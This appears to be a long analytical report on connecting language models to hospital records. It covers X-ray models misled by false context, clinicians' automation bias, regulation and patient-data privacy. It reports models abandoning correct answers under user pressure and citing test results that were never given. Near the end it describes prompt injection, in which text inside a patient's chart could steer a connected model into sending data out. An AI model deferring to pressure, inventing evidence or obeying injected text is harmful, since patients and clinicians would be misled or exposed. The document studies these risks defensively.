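Radiologists normally look at earlier scans and the indication, which is the referring doctor's reason for the examination. A line on today's X-ray is more significant if comparison with yesterday's shows that it has moved. Withholding this information from a model would keep out misleading text, but it would also remove context that radiologists use.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) measured both effects on the same 240 chest X-rays in *MC-CXR*. Ten models chose the main finding from 12 options, so guessing would score about 8%. A radiologist rewrote the true indications and earlier reports to suggest a plausible but wrong finding.

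| Accuracy | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 30.4% | 21.2% | 28.3% |
| With true indication | 37.1% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| With true earlier report | 41.2% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| With earlier X-ray | 30.8% | 14.2% | 28.7% |
| With misleading indication | 27.9% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| With misleading earlier report | 15.4% | 11.2% | 21.7% |

A true earlier report improved all ten models, and a true indication improved eight. The earlier X-ray without its report helped five models slightly and made the other five worse. The models were evidently better at using another person's description of an old X-ray than at comparing two X-rays. On average across the models, the misleading report reversed 61% of the answers that had been correct from the X-ray alone.

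The low scores partly reflect the test, which allowed only one answer from a list of overlapping findings. They still show that these general models read chest X-rays poorly in spring 2026, so much of the benefit of a true report may have come from the text itself. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays often had enough information to predict what a later X-ray would show. A model that reports a patient's known heart failure looks accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

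A model built for X-rays can do much better. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million of the clinic's X-ray studies. MAIRA-X drafts a report from the current X-ray and, where available, an earlier one. It covers nine kinds of lines and tubes, including central venous catheters, breathing tubes and chest drains, and describes where each tip lies and whether it has moved. Epidural catheters are not among the nine, so MAIRA-X would not help with the woman's enoxaparin.

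Nine radiologists compared its drafts with the original reports, and three of them reviewed each study. Their ratings cover 561 X-ray studies.

| Share of reports | MAIRA-X | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| With a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| With at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |

When three senior radiologists reviewed the critical errors again, the rates fell to 3.1% and 1.2%. The drafts were therefore close to radiologists' reports in quality, but more likely to leave something out, as were the text summaries of hospital stays.

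MAIRA-X was also better than its predecessor, MAIRA-2, at describing whether a line was new, moved, removed or unchanged, with an F1 score of 86.0 compared with 76.7. MAIRA-2 can also use earlier scans, so access to them does not explain the improvement. MAIRA-X was weakest at recognizing misplaced lines, which made up only 7.7% of the lines in its data. A report matters most in these cases, because a misplaced tube may need moving at once. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every line on the image.

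People also get mixed results from using context. In *CheXthought* (2026), annotators interpreted chest X-rays and explained their reasoning. On images where only some annotators mentioned the patient's history, those who did performed better than the others on 29.4% of images and worse on 26.7%, with an average advantage of only 1.4 percentage points. Annotators chose whether to use the history, so it may not have caused the difference.

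### Reading the image before the record

The conflicting results make sense if models largely follow the text they receive, since accurate reports would then raise their scores and misleading ones would lower them. A model could keep more of the benefit if it interpreted the image before receiving the record, then explained where its interpretation and the record disagreed. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, with mostly disappointing results.

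Putting the image first in the prompt does not seem to help. With the report present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer after an image swap in 4.7% of trials when the image came first and 4.9% when the text came first. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no clear difference. Restrepo and colleagues told models to prioritize the image and also saw no meaningful change.

More specific instructions may work better. Lee and colleagues tried two on GPT-5.5, using 73 X-rays that it had read correctly without any text.

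| Instruction | Answers reversed by misleading earlier report | Answers reversed by misleading draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| Treat the current image as the main evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image when the text disagrees | 37.0% | 41.1% |

The last instruction prevented many errors, but the researchers did not repeat the tests with correct reports. A model that reads X-rays poorly could lose accuracy if it relied on its own reading instead of a correct report.

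A stronger version of the idea is to make the model commit to an answer first. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions about scans. After each model answered, a user disagreed, sometimes attaching a fake prescription with the opposite diagnosis. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. The prescription made one model more likely to give in and another less likely. Sometimes a model said it rejected the prescription and at first kept its correct answer, but 40% of those conversations still ended with the wrong answer.

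An insistent user puts more pressure on a model than a report in the record does, and larger models may resist that pressure better. Still, an early answer offers little protection if the same model can revise it later.

Software could instead separate the two steps. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which one model only answers narrow questions about a chest CT scan. An agent decides which questions matter for the patient, and a language model makes small corrections to a draft report based on the answers. The reports were more accurate than those of competing systems, but this does not show that the system stays accurate when the patient's record is misleading.

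A direct test would store the model's reading of the image before it received any text, then measure the model's errors with true and false records. The software could also show the clinician the stored reading whenever the final answer differed from it. That disagreement would be the most useful part of the answer if, for example, the X-ray still showed a line that the record listed as removed.

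## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Almost every hospital that connects a model to patient records relies on a clinician to check the output. This protects patients only if the clinician notices the errors. Clinicians may miss them, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the safety of the first version of AI Consult, which gave clinicians a language model's advice about their patients. Clinicians at Penda Health's 16 clinics used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The review sampled 1,469 of the consultations in which clinicians used the tool. Trained Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes to see what clinicians did with the advice.

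| Finding | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| No change to the notes after the advice | 917 | 62% |
| Potentially harmful advice from the model | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice that appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes that the tool helped reduce or remove | 118 | 8.0% |
| Risky plan kept despite helpful advice | 362 | 25% |

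Some of the model's mistakes were easy to spot, such as expanding "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The harmful advice was harder to recognize, because it mostly involved an unsuitable medicine or failed to raise a serious diagnosis. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42. Of the 118 improvements, the tool helped remove the risk completely in 67 visits and reduce it in 51.

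Harmful advice therefore reached the final notes more often than helpful advice changed them:

harmful advice adopted: 67 / 115 ≈ 58%

helpful advice adopted: 118 / (118 + 362) ≈ 25%

Agweyu and colleagues put the second figure at 22% and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. But part of the gap may reflect how rarely clinicians changed their notes. The team audited the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan. Because the audit covered only those cases, ten of which came from a single reviewer, it can't show how much of the gap this explains.

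The tool helped reduce a risk in 118 visits, and its harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67, so the asymmetry also doesn't mean that it did more harm than good. But there was no comparison group without the tool, and some clinicians might have corrected their own mistakes anyway.

Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. This is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to rule out occasional harm. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/67, or about 4.5%.

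In a parallel study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when it gave unsuitable advice, such as suggesting a drug their clinic did not have. The model also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. Clinicians who see enough of these mistakes may stop reading its advice, including the advice that matters.

### Errors that add up

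The cases in which the model endorsed a clinician's mistake fit an argument from a recent *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarizes the article as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

A second check works best when the two checkers make different mistakes. If a model gave bad advice in 8% of cases and clinicians independently missed a fifth of it, only 1.6% of cases would end with an unnoticed error. But the model's answer depends on what the clinician tells it. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the leg clot wrongly believes that her epidural catheter is out, and asks only for the enoxaparin dose for a patient with no lines. The model gives a dose, which seems to confirm the doctor's plan. Access to the record could prevent this if the model looks for the catheter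 and challenges the doctor's assumption.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half received accurate suggestions for all six cases, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three.

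*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The model suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited muscle test results that the physicians had never received.

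Physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if they did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered their scores by about 23 points in the affected cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model at all. Bihorac notes that everyone took the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but physicians who had taken it still did worse when given flawed advice.

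*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether junior clinicians could find errors. They caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

One proposed remedy is to have clinicians form their own opinion before they see the model's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first. However, in a November 2026 experiment described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), the accuracy of 48 physicians fell from about 81% to 58% as researchers gradually reduced the reliability of their AI tool for classifying heart sounds from 90% to zero. Only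 six of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the tool had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

In the last stage, physicians who had formed their own opinion first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two findings are compatible, because committing to an answer may make a doctor less deferential without making that answer any better. The heart-sound experiment was small, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and few hospital tools would fail so abruptly.

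Better models will make fewer errors, but doctors may also check them less. In the JAMA podcast *Multiple Reasoning Models and the Future of AI Chatbots*, the Stanford researchers Jonathan Chen and Ethan Goh discuss whether more capable AI could lead to more overlooked harm. If a model makes ten errors in 100 answers and doctors catch half, five get through. If a better model makes only four, fewer get through even if doctors catch none. In this example, overlooked harm would rise only if doctors also used the better model more often or for riskier decisions, which is quite likely.

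Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On such cases, a doctor who overruled the model would usually make the answer worse. Unlike patient records, however, cases prepared for a test normally come with the important facts already collected.

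### Editing drafts at NYU Langone

A clinician who edits a model's draft has to find its errors while also improving the prose. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied this at NYU Langone Health in New York. It compared physicians' summaries of 100 past hospital stays, each lasting four to eight days, with drafts from an Epic tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

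Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. Eight attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for patients' care) then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who or what had written them.

| | AI drafts | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
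| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Comparisons in which this version had fewer false statements after editing | 9.5% | 26.0% |

In the remaining 64.5% of comparisons, the attending physicians saw no difference in false statements. Most of the differences that favored physicians' summaries were slight. The attending physicians found the edited AI drafts more complete and rated them about the same overall as the physicians' summaries.

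Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. That is probably part of the explanation, since residents added much less text to them. But residents also left more errors in the AI drafts, so they may have edited them less partly because they missed needed corrections. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much each explanation contributed, because nobody counted the false statements before editing.

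William Small, who led the study, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The residents did not know which drafts came from a model, so if they trusted the AI drafts too much, the likely cause was the polished writing, and a "written by AI" label would do little about that.

Many of the errors were about the order of events. The tool had to summarize summaries because its context window was small, a workaround that newer models no longer need. The three-minute limit made the residents' task hard, though a doctor with several patients to discharge may not have much more time.

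### Stanford's discharge summaries

Stanford tested a newer tool, MedAgentBrief, in live use from August 1 to October 11, 2025. The tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new draft every night for each patient in a 24-bed unit. The 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could ignore them. They used text from the drafts for 57% of the 384 patients they discharged.

Physicians gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, and saw no potential for harm in 88. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the omitted information included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis.

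A physician rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft correctly described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course, and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the omission posed no risk.

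These results show that physicians can find errors in drafts, but not how many they miss. The people who used the drafts reported the errors themselves, so an error that nobody noticed would not appear in the figures. The feedback was also mainly on drafts that physicians had found good enough to use. They commented on 40% of those and on only 7% of the drafts they did not use.

The logged time savings were smaller than physicians' estimates. Nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but in the system's logs the typical time fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes. That drop could have been chance, because only seven physicians had usable data. The logs may also miss part of the work, since they recorded time in the discharge summary itself and a physician who writes one from scratch also spends time reading the chart. April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on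 the study, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The Stanford team attributes the drop to physicians revising drafts, which takes less mental effort than starting with an empty page. This is plausible, but two of the ten physicians who answered the survey had higher burnout scores afterwards, and three reported a higher mental workload. The pilot had no comparison group, so a quieter period on the ward could also have lowered the average.

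The hospital kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026, before its record vendor introduced a similar tool. The evidence from the pilot may not apply to the replacement.

### Links from each statement to its source

Developers have tried to make checking faster by linking each statement to the record entry it came from. NYU Langone added such links after its study. Duke Health built its search tool, Scout, around them. When a clinician asks Scout a question, an agent plans which notes, results and uploaded documents to search, then writes an answer that cites a source for each claim. For a claim from a note, the clinician can open an "evidence card" that shows the relevant passage.

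In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff from seven specialties complete ten cases each. The tasks resembled their normal work, such as preparing a cancer patient's case for discussion by specialists. Each participant did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. Participants were instructed to verify Scout's answers. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

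| | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Doubt about own performance, from 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout on a ten-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 0.20-point loss to a 0.61-point gain, which excludes the half-point loss the researchers set as their limit. Completeness rose by 0.84 points. This is the best evidence so far that clinicians can work faster with a record tool and check its answers without a noticeable loss of quality.

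The trial can't show how much the links contributed, because no group used Scout without them. Gao and colleagues suggest that participants felt less sure of their work because they had not found the information themselves. Some doubt may be useful if it leads people to open the links. The physicians who scored the work had also written the cases, and each specialty had only two to six participants.

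Links to the source make some errors much easier to find than others. Ashoo divides checking into three steps: whether the source contains the claim, whether the model interpreted the source correctly, and whether the conclusion follows for the particular patient. A link speeds up the first step but helps less with the other two, and it can't reveal what the model left out.

An outdated entry can also pass the first step. Duke's team reviewed 187 claims from Scout by hand and found six without proper support. Some of these relied on old information that later notes contradicted, so a link would have led to a real entry that appeared to confirm the claim. Two others were true but had no suitable citation. The automatic checker had flagged 17 claims, 11 of them wrongly, which gives reason to suspect that automatic error counts for similar tools are too high.

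### The time that checking takes

Scout saved participants about 3.6 minutes per case, counting the time they spent checking its answers to their own satisfaction. A thorough check would take far longer. Clinicians testing VeriFact needed nearly two and a half minutes per statement, so the time Scout saved would be enough to check one or two statements that way.

Links reduce the cost, but not enough to check everything. If opening a link and reading the passage took ten seconds, checking a summary with 60 claims would take:

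60 × 10 seconds = 10 minutes

That is slightly longer than Duke's participants needed to do the whole task without AI, so clinicians who save time are almost certainly checking selectively. It makes sense to check what would change the decision. For the woman with the leg clot, that includes searching the record for a catheter or a heparin reaction if the answer mentions neither.

If a ChatEHR query saved 3.6 minutes instead of the assumed ten, Stanford's estimate of $2.2 million a year would fall to about $800,000. Even that may be too high, because Duke's tasks were probably longer than most ChatEHR queries.

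Hospitals can't rely on users to report the errors they find. Only about 5% of Stanford's users gave feedback on ChatEHR, and Scout's users rated 4.2% of 6,641 queries. At the Brussels hospital that runs its assistant on its own network, reports fell as use became routine. The tool may have improved, or users may have stopped reporting the errors they found. A hospital can tell which only by checking a random sample of answers itself.

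### What the law expects of the clinician

US law also depends on the clinician's check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
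- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. A tool that recommends an enoxaparin dose and shows the patient's creatinine, weight and the dosing rule from the drug's label could plausibly meet the fourth condition. A model that reads X-rays does not meet the first condition. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify for the exemption, because a clinician may not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

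The fourth condition concerns whether a clinician *can* review the basis of a recommendation, but in the experiments with planted errors, many clinicians did not do so effectively. Ashoo also points out that a language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, so the explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its conclusion. A link to the creatinine result gives the clinician firmer evidence to check.

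Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, takes a similar approach. According to Seugling, guidance from November 2026 allows AI to collect histories, reconcile medicine lists and draft a prevention plan for the annual wellness visit, as long as a clinician reviews each one.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. This covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act requires human oversight of such systems, and the people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness alone may not help much, given how the trained physicians in Pakistan performed.

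These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. European device law applies in the meantime.

If a wrong answer harms a patient, the doctor is the most obvious person to hold responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy in 2024 that holds doctors accountable for harm from their use of AI. The policy doesn't decide malpractice lawsuits, in which US courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. A hospital may be held responsible for its employees' actions or for choosing a tool carelessly, and a patient may also try to sue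 the vendor.

Doctors may face legal risk for overruling AI as well as for following it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagreed with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This gives doctors a reason to accept answers they doubt, which undermines their role in catching errors.

A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients will be able to claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence, but they will still have to show that the defect caused the harm. That could be difficult if a doctor read the software's wrong answer and approved it.

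## Who can see the data when a hospital connects a model

Connecting a model to patient records sends the data to more computers and possibly to more people. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the leg clot asks the model about her enoxaparin dose. Details of her medicines, her kidney function and any past reaction to heparin may pass through several systems, some of which keep a copy.

### The path of one query

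| Step | What could leak | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician opens the tool | Staff could look up someone they are not treating | Access rights and audit logs |
| Software extracts entries from the record | It could fetch the wrong patient's data or far more than the question needs | A pass tied to one user and one patient, and caps on the amount |
| The model processes the text | Another company's servers receive it | Running the model locally, or a contract and encryption |
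| The system saves the conversation | Facts from the record now exist in a second place | Short retention and deletion |
| Someone reuses the saved data | A model trained on it could repeat it | A ban on training, or separate approval for it |

Most tools give the model the same access as the person asking, so it cannot open a chart that the user could not open. This does little about staff who misuse their access. Hospitals often let clinicians open almost any chart, because an emergency doctor may need one without warning. An employee curious about a neighbor's illness used to have to read through the notes, but a model can summarize them in seconds. Audit logs can expose such misuse afterwards if they record which patient the model looked up and someone reviews them.

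Saved conversations are easy to overlook. The record system controls who can open a patient's chart, but a separate chat system may control who can read a summary of it. A doctor who moves to another department and loses access to the chart might still have the old summary in their past chats.

### A local model in Brussels

Saint-Luc, the Brussels university hospital mentioned earlier, keeps the whole path inside its own network. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe an assistant that appears as a chat window within the hospital's Epic software. It runs on Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. A query works as follows:

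1. When the clinician opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token, a temporary digital pass. The token limits what the assistant can fetch according to the user's role, the selected patient and the permissions set for the application.
2. The software requests the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunizations, with the date of each clinical entry.
3. It adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's own files, such as notes and radiology reports, and stops at 50,000 characters.
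4. If the clinician wants outside records, it fetches up to ten recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from the Brussels health network.
5. The model writes an answer and lists its sources, which the clinician can open inside Epic.

The assistant can also search medical literature. A search sent to an outside website could reveal something about the patient, so the hospital downloaded a selection of the literature and searches its own copy.

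One component, the collection of hospital guidelines and procedures, is outside the building in a private area of Microsoft's cloud. The assistant reaches it through a secured gateway. The documents contain no patient data, and the team states that no patient data leave the hospital's network. But each search sends out a numerical version of the query, so keeping patient data inside the network depends on keeping patient details out of the query.

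The team also states that the application stores nothing after a session ends. Yet the chat window lists earlier conversations, and the researchers counted 20,225 messages over five months. Perhaps the system discards what it extracts from the record and keeps the conversations, but a conversation can contain the same facts. To protect patients' anonymity, the researchers sorted the pilot's conversations by their titles and opening messages alone, without reading the model's responses. A hospital copying this design should still decide how long to keep conversations and who may read them, since running a model locally settles neither question.

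The hospital first piloted the assistant with 28 physicians for a month. It then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it between May 8 and October 13, 2025. Just over half of these users used it at least weekly. The study shows that a local system can attract regular users, but it did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

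The server cost $400,000, which the team acknowledges most hospitals could not afford. It has far more capacity than the assistant needs. It can handle about two requests per second, so if each message required only one request, five months of messages would take:

20,225 / 2 ≈ 10,100 seconds, or less than three hours

Saint-Luc also uses the server for research, medical coding and training models. The team estimates that a hospital that wants only an assistant could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000, not counting the staff to maintain it.

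In the Finnish study, models that a hospital can run itself were good at looking things up. In other studies, they did less well at reviewing medicines for the NHS and reading X-rays. None of these studies tested Saint-Luc's model, so they don't show how much accuracy the hospital gives up for privacy.

### ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic

When a hospital connects its Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals, the data goes to an outside company. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (September 2026) announced the connection. UCSF Health is a pilot partner, and the healthcare launch partners also include Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital.

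According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin can read notes, medicines, conditions, visits and laboratory results, but it cannot change a record, place an order or message a patient. Each clinician must sign in with a personal Epic account, and the plugin can open only the charts that Epic allows that clinician to see. The hospital's administrators choose which staff can use the plugin, and they try it with invented patients in a test version of Epic before connecting real records.

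In the example questions, the user types the patient's full name or record number into the chat. At Saint-Luc, the token ties the assistant to the patient already selected in Epic. Typing a name is more flexible but makes it easier to retrieve the wrong patient's record when two patients have similar names. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside the Epic screen, which may reduce this risk.

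OpenAI does not train its models on content from the hospital product, according to its *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The product also offers audit logs and lets a hospital hold its own encryption keys. These keys help protect stored data, but the servers must still process the chart in readable form for the model to answer questions about it.

By default, the company keeps the content for a long time. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) states that it retains content for as long as its contract with the hospital lasts, unless a user deletes it or the hospital sets a shorter period. At ChatEHR's rate of about 300 queries a day, a three-year contract would leave this many exchanges in storage:

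300 × 365 × 3 = 328,500

If the hospital kept conversations for 30 days, it would hold about 9,000 at any time. The model would still receive everything it needed to answer each question, but a thief or a careless administrator could expose only a small fraction as much data. However, deleting conversations sooner would leave the hospital with less evidence when investigating an error or a snooping employee.

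Hospitals that build their own tools on OpenAI's models, instead of using ChatGPT, can have stricter terms. The guide lists four options:

| Option | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | OpenAI does not keep it, if the hospital uses eligible functions |
| Modified abuse monitoring | OpenAI does not log it to check for abuse, but the service may save it so that a function works |
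| Safety retention | OpenAI logs it for possible human review only if software flags a possible violation or the law requires it |
| Eyes off | OpenAI logs it, but staff do not read it unless the law requires them to |

OpenAI can choose which option applies unless the hospital has signed separate terms. A hospital that wants zero retention therefore needs a contract that requires it.

The contract does not cover some features. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes an improved memory feature that draws on a user's past chats, and scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected application. Both are off by default, but if an administrator turns them on, staff must keep patient information out of them. That could be hard to enforce, because a memory built from past chats is most useful to a doctor when those chats are about patients.

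OpenAI also reported that physicians considered answers based on connected records safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings. They did not consider the answer safe in about 39 ratings. The answers covered tasks such as reviewing medicines and preparing for visits. OpenAI evaluated its own product, and the figure does not show how many answers left out a relevant fact.

### Connections to other applications

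Patient data can also pass through OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from medical literature and has moved from a separate website into the health record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* describes a version that connects published evidence to a patient's procedures, medicines, allergies and other conditions. The tool went live inside the record at the University of Texas Medical Branch in March 2026, and clinicians there sign in with their normal hospital accounts (UTMB, 2026).

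On December 4, OpenEvidence began offering the connection free to hospitals across the United States (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). It works with any record system and comes with a business associate agreement, according to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. A free product may be the only option for a small clinic that cannot afford a server like Saint-Luc's. But the company still has to earn money, so the clinic should make sure the contract rules out any commercial use of its patients' data.

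*Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's AI agents would be able to fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' software. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that the tools are due in 2027, so most hospitals will have to wait, and that developers can distribute ready-made connectors from March of that year. Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software on the same timetable, but it has not specified what they will be able to do there.

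Each connected service is another recipient of patient data. If an agent booked a ride home for the woman with the leg clot, the transport company would need her address and perhaps to know that she uses a wheelchair. An agent composing the request from her chart might also include her diagnosis, which the company would not need. The hospital would have to limit which fields the agent can send and check whether it needs a separate contract with the company. OpenAI's agreement, for example, does not automatically cover outside services that a hospital connects to ChatGPT.

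Seth Howard, an Epic executive, said that the company can't be the gatekeeper of every application and that patients and health systems decide which ones connect. Hospitals therefore have a lot of checking to do. In the same discussion, Brendan Keeler, a specialist in connecting health software, said that some developers use software that operates the screen as a person would, because it can reach functions that the official connections lack. That software may also see everything on the screen, whereas an official connection can be limited to certain types of entry.

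A connected model may also mistake text in a patient's record for an instruction, and charts contain letters, messages and uploaded documents from many people outside the hospital. If the model can only read, the likely result is a bad answer, but if it can also send messages or use other applications, it could pass patient data to someone who should not have it. The read-only link to Epic prevents changes to the chart, but hospitals can connect the same ChatGPT workspace to Slack, Google Drive and other services. Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping the model that reads charts away from tools that send data out, or by requiring a person to approve each transfer.

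### What US law requires

HIPAA applies to providers, insurers and the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. A hospital may use a patient's data for treatment without asking permission each time. Its business associate agreement with a company such as OpenAI must require the company to protect the data and report breaches.

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to use, request and share only the patient information needed for the purpose. The standard does not apply to information that a provider requests or receives to treat someone, so a surgeon can send a patient's full history to a cardiologist without justifying every page.

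A software company that runs a language model is not a health care provider, so a hospital cannot assume that the exception covers everything it sends to the company. Hospital staff also have limits on their access based on their role, although the hospital's policy can give treating doctors the whole record if their work requires it. A hospital could reasonably argue that a doctor who may read the entire chart may also use software to read it. That argument is stronger for the doctor's question about enoxaparin than for a billing clerk's question about an unpaid invoice, because billing is not treatment.

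An OpenAI contract template, which appears to date from November 2024 and may since have been replaced, commits the company to reasonable efforts to limit the data it uses. But under it, both sides also agree that all patient information the hospital sends is the minimum necessary. The hospital therefore has to decide what that minimum is before it connects the record, and OpenAI can cite the clause if anyone later argues that it received too much.

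The template contains other terms that hospitals might not expect:

- The hospital must test the service for accuracy in its own uses.
- OpenAI's total liability under the healthcare terms has a cap, which is $1 million or three times what the hospital paid in the past year, whichever is greater.
- The hospital must not have agreed to any patient's request for privacy restrictions that could affect OpenAI's use of the data.

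The cap could be far below the cost of a serious breach. For a hospital with a million patients, $1 million would come to one dollar per patient. The last term affects patients more directly. HIPAA lets them ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their data, though the hospital can usually refuse. A hospital that wanted to let patients opt out of sharing their charts with the model would need to block access to those charts by technical means or negotiate different terms.

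### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data, which it classes as a special category, unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so a hospital may not need each patient's consent to use a model. If an outside company processes the data, the hospital needs a contract with it, and further rules apply if the data leave Europe.

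The GDPR also requires data minimization, which limits the data to what the purpose requires. Unlike HIPAA's standard, it has no general exception for treatment. Treatment can justify using a large part of the record, but the hospital must be able to explain why. The hospital must also assess the risks before any high-risk processing, which includes large-scale use of health data. Saint-Luc did this before launch and consulted its data protection officer.

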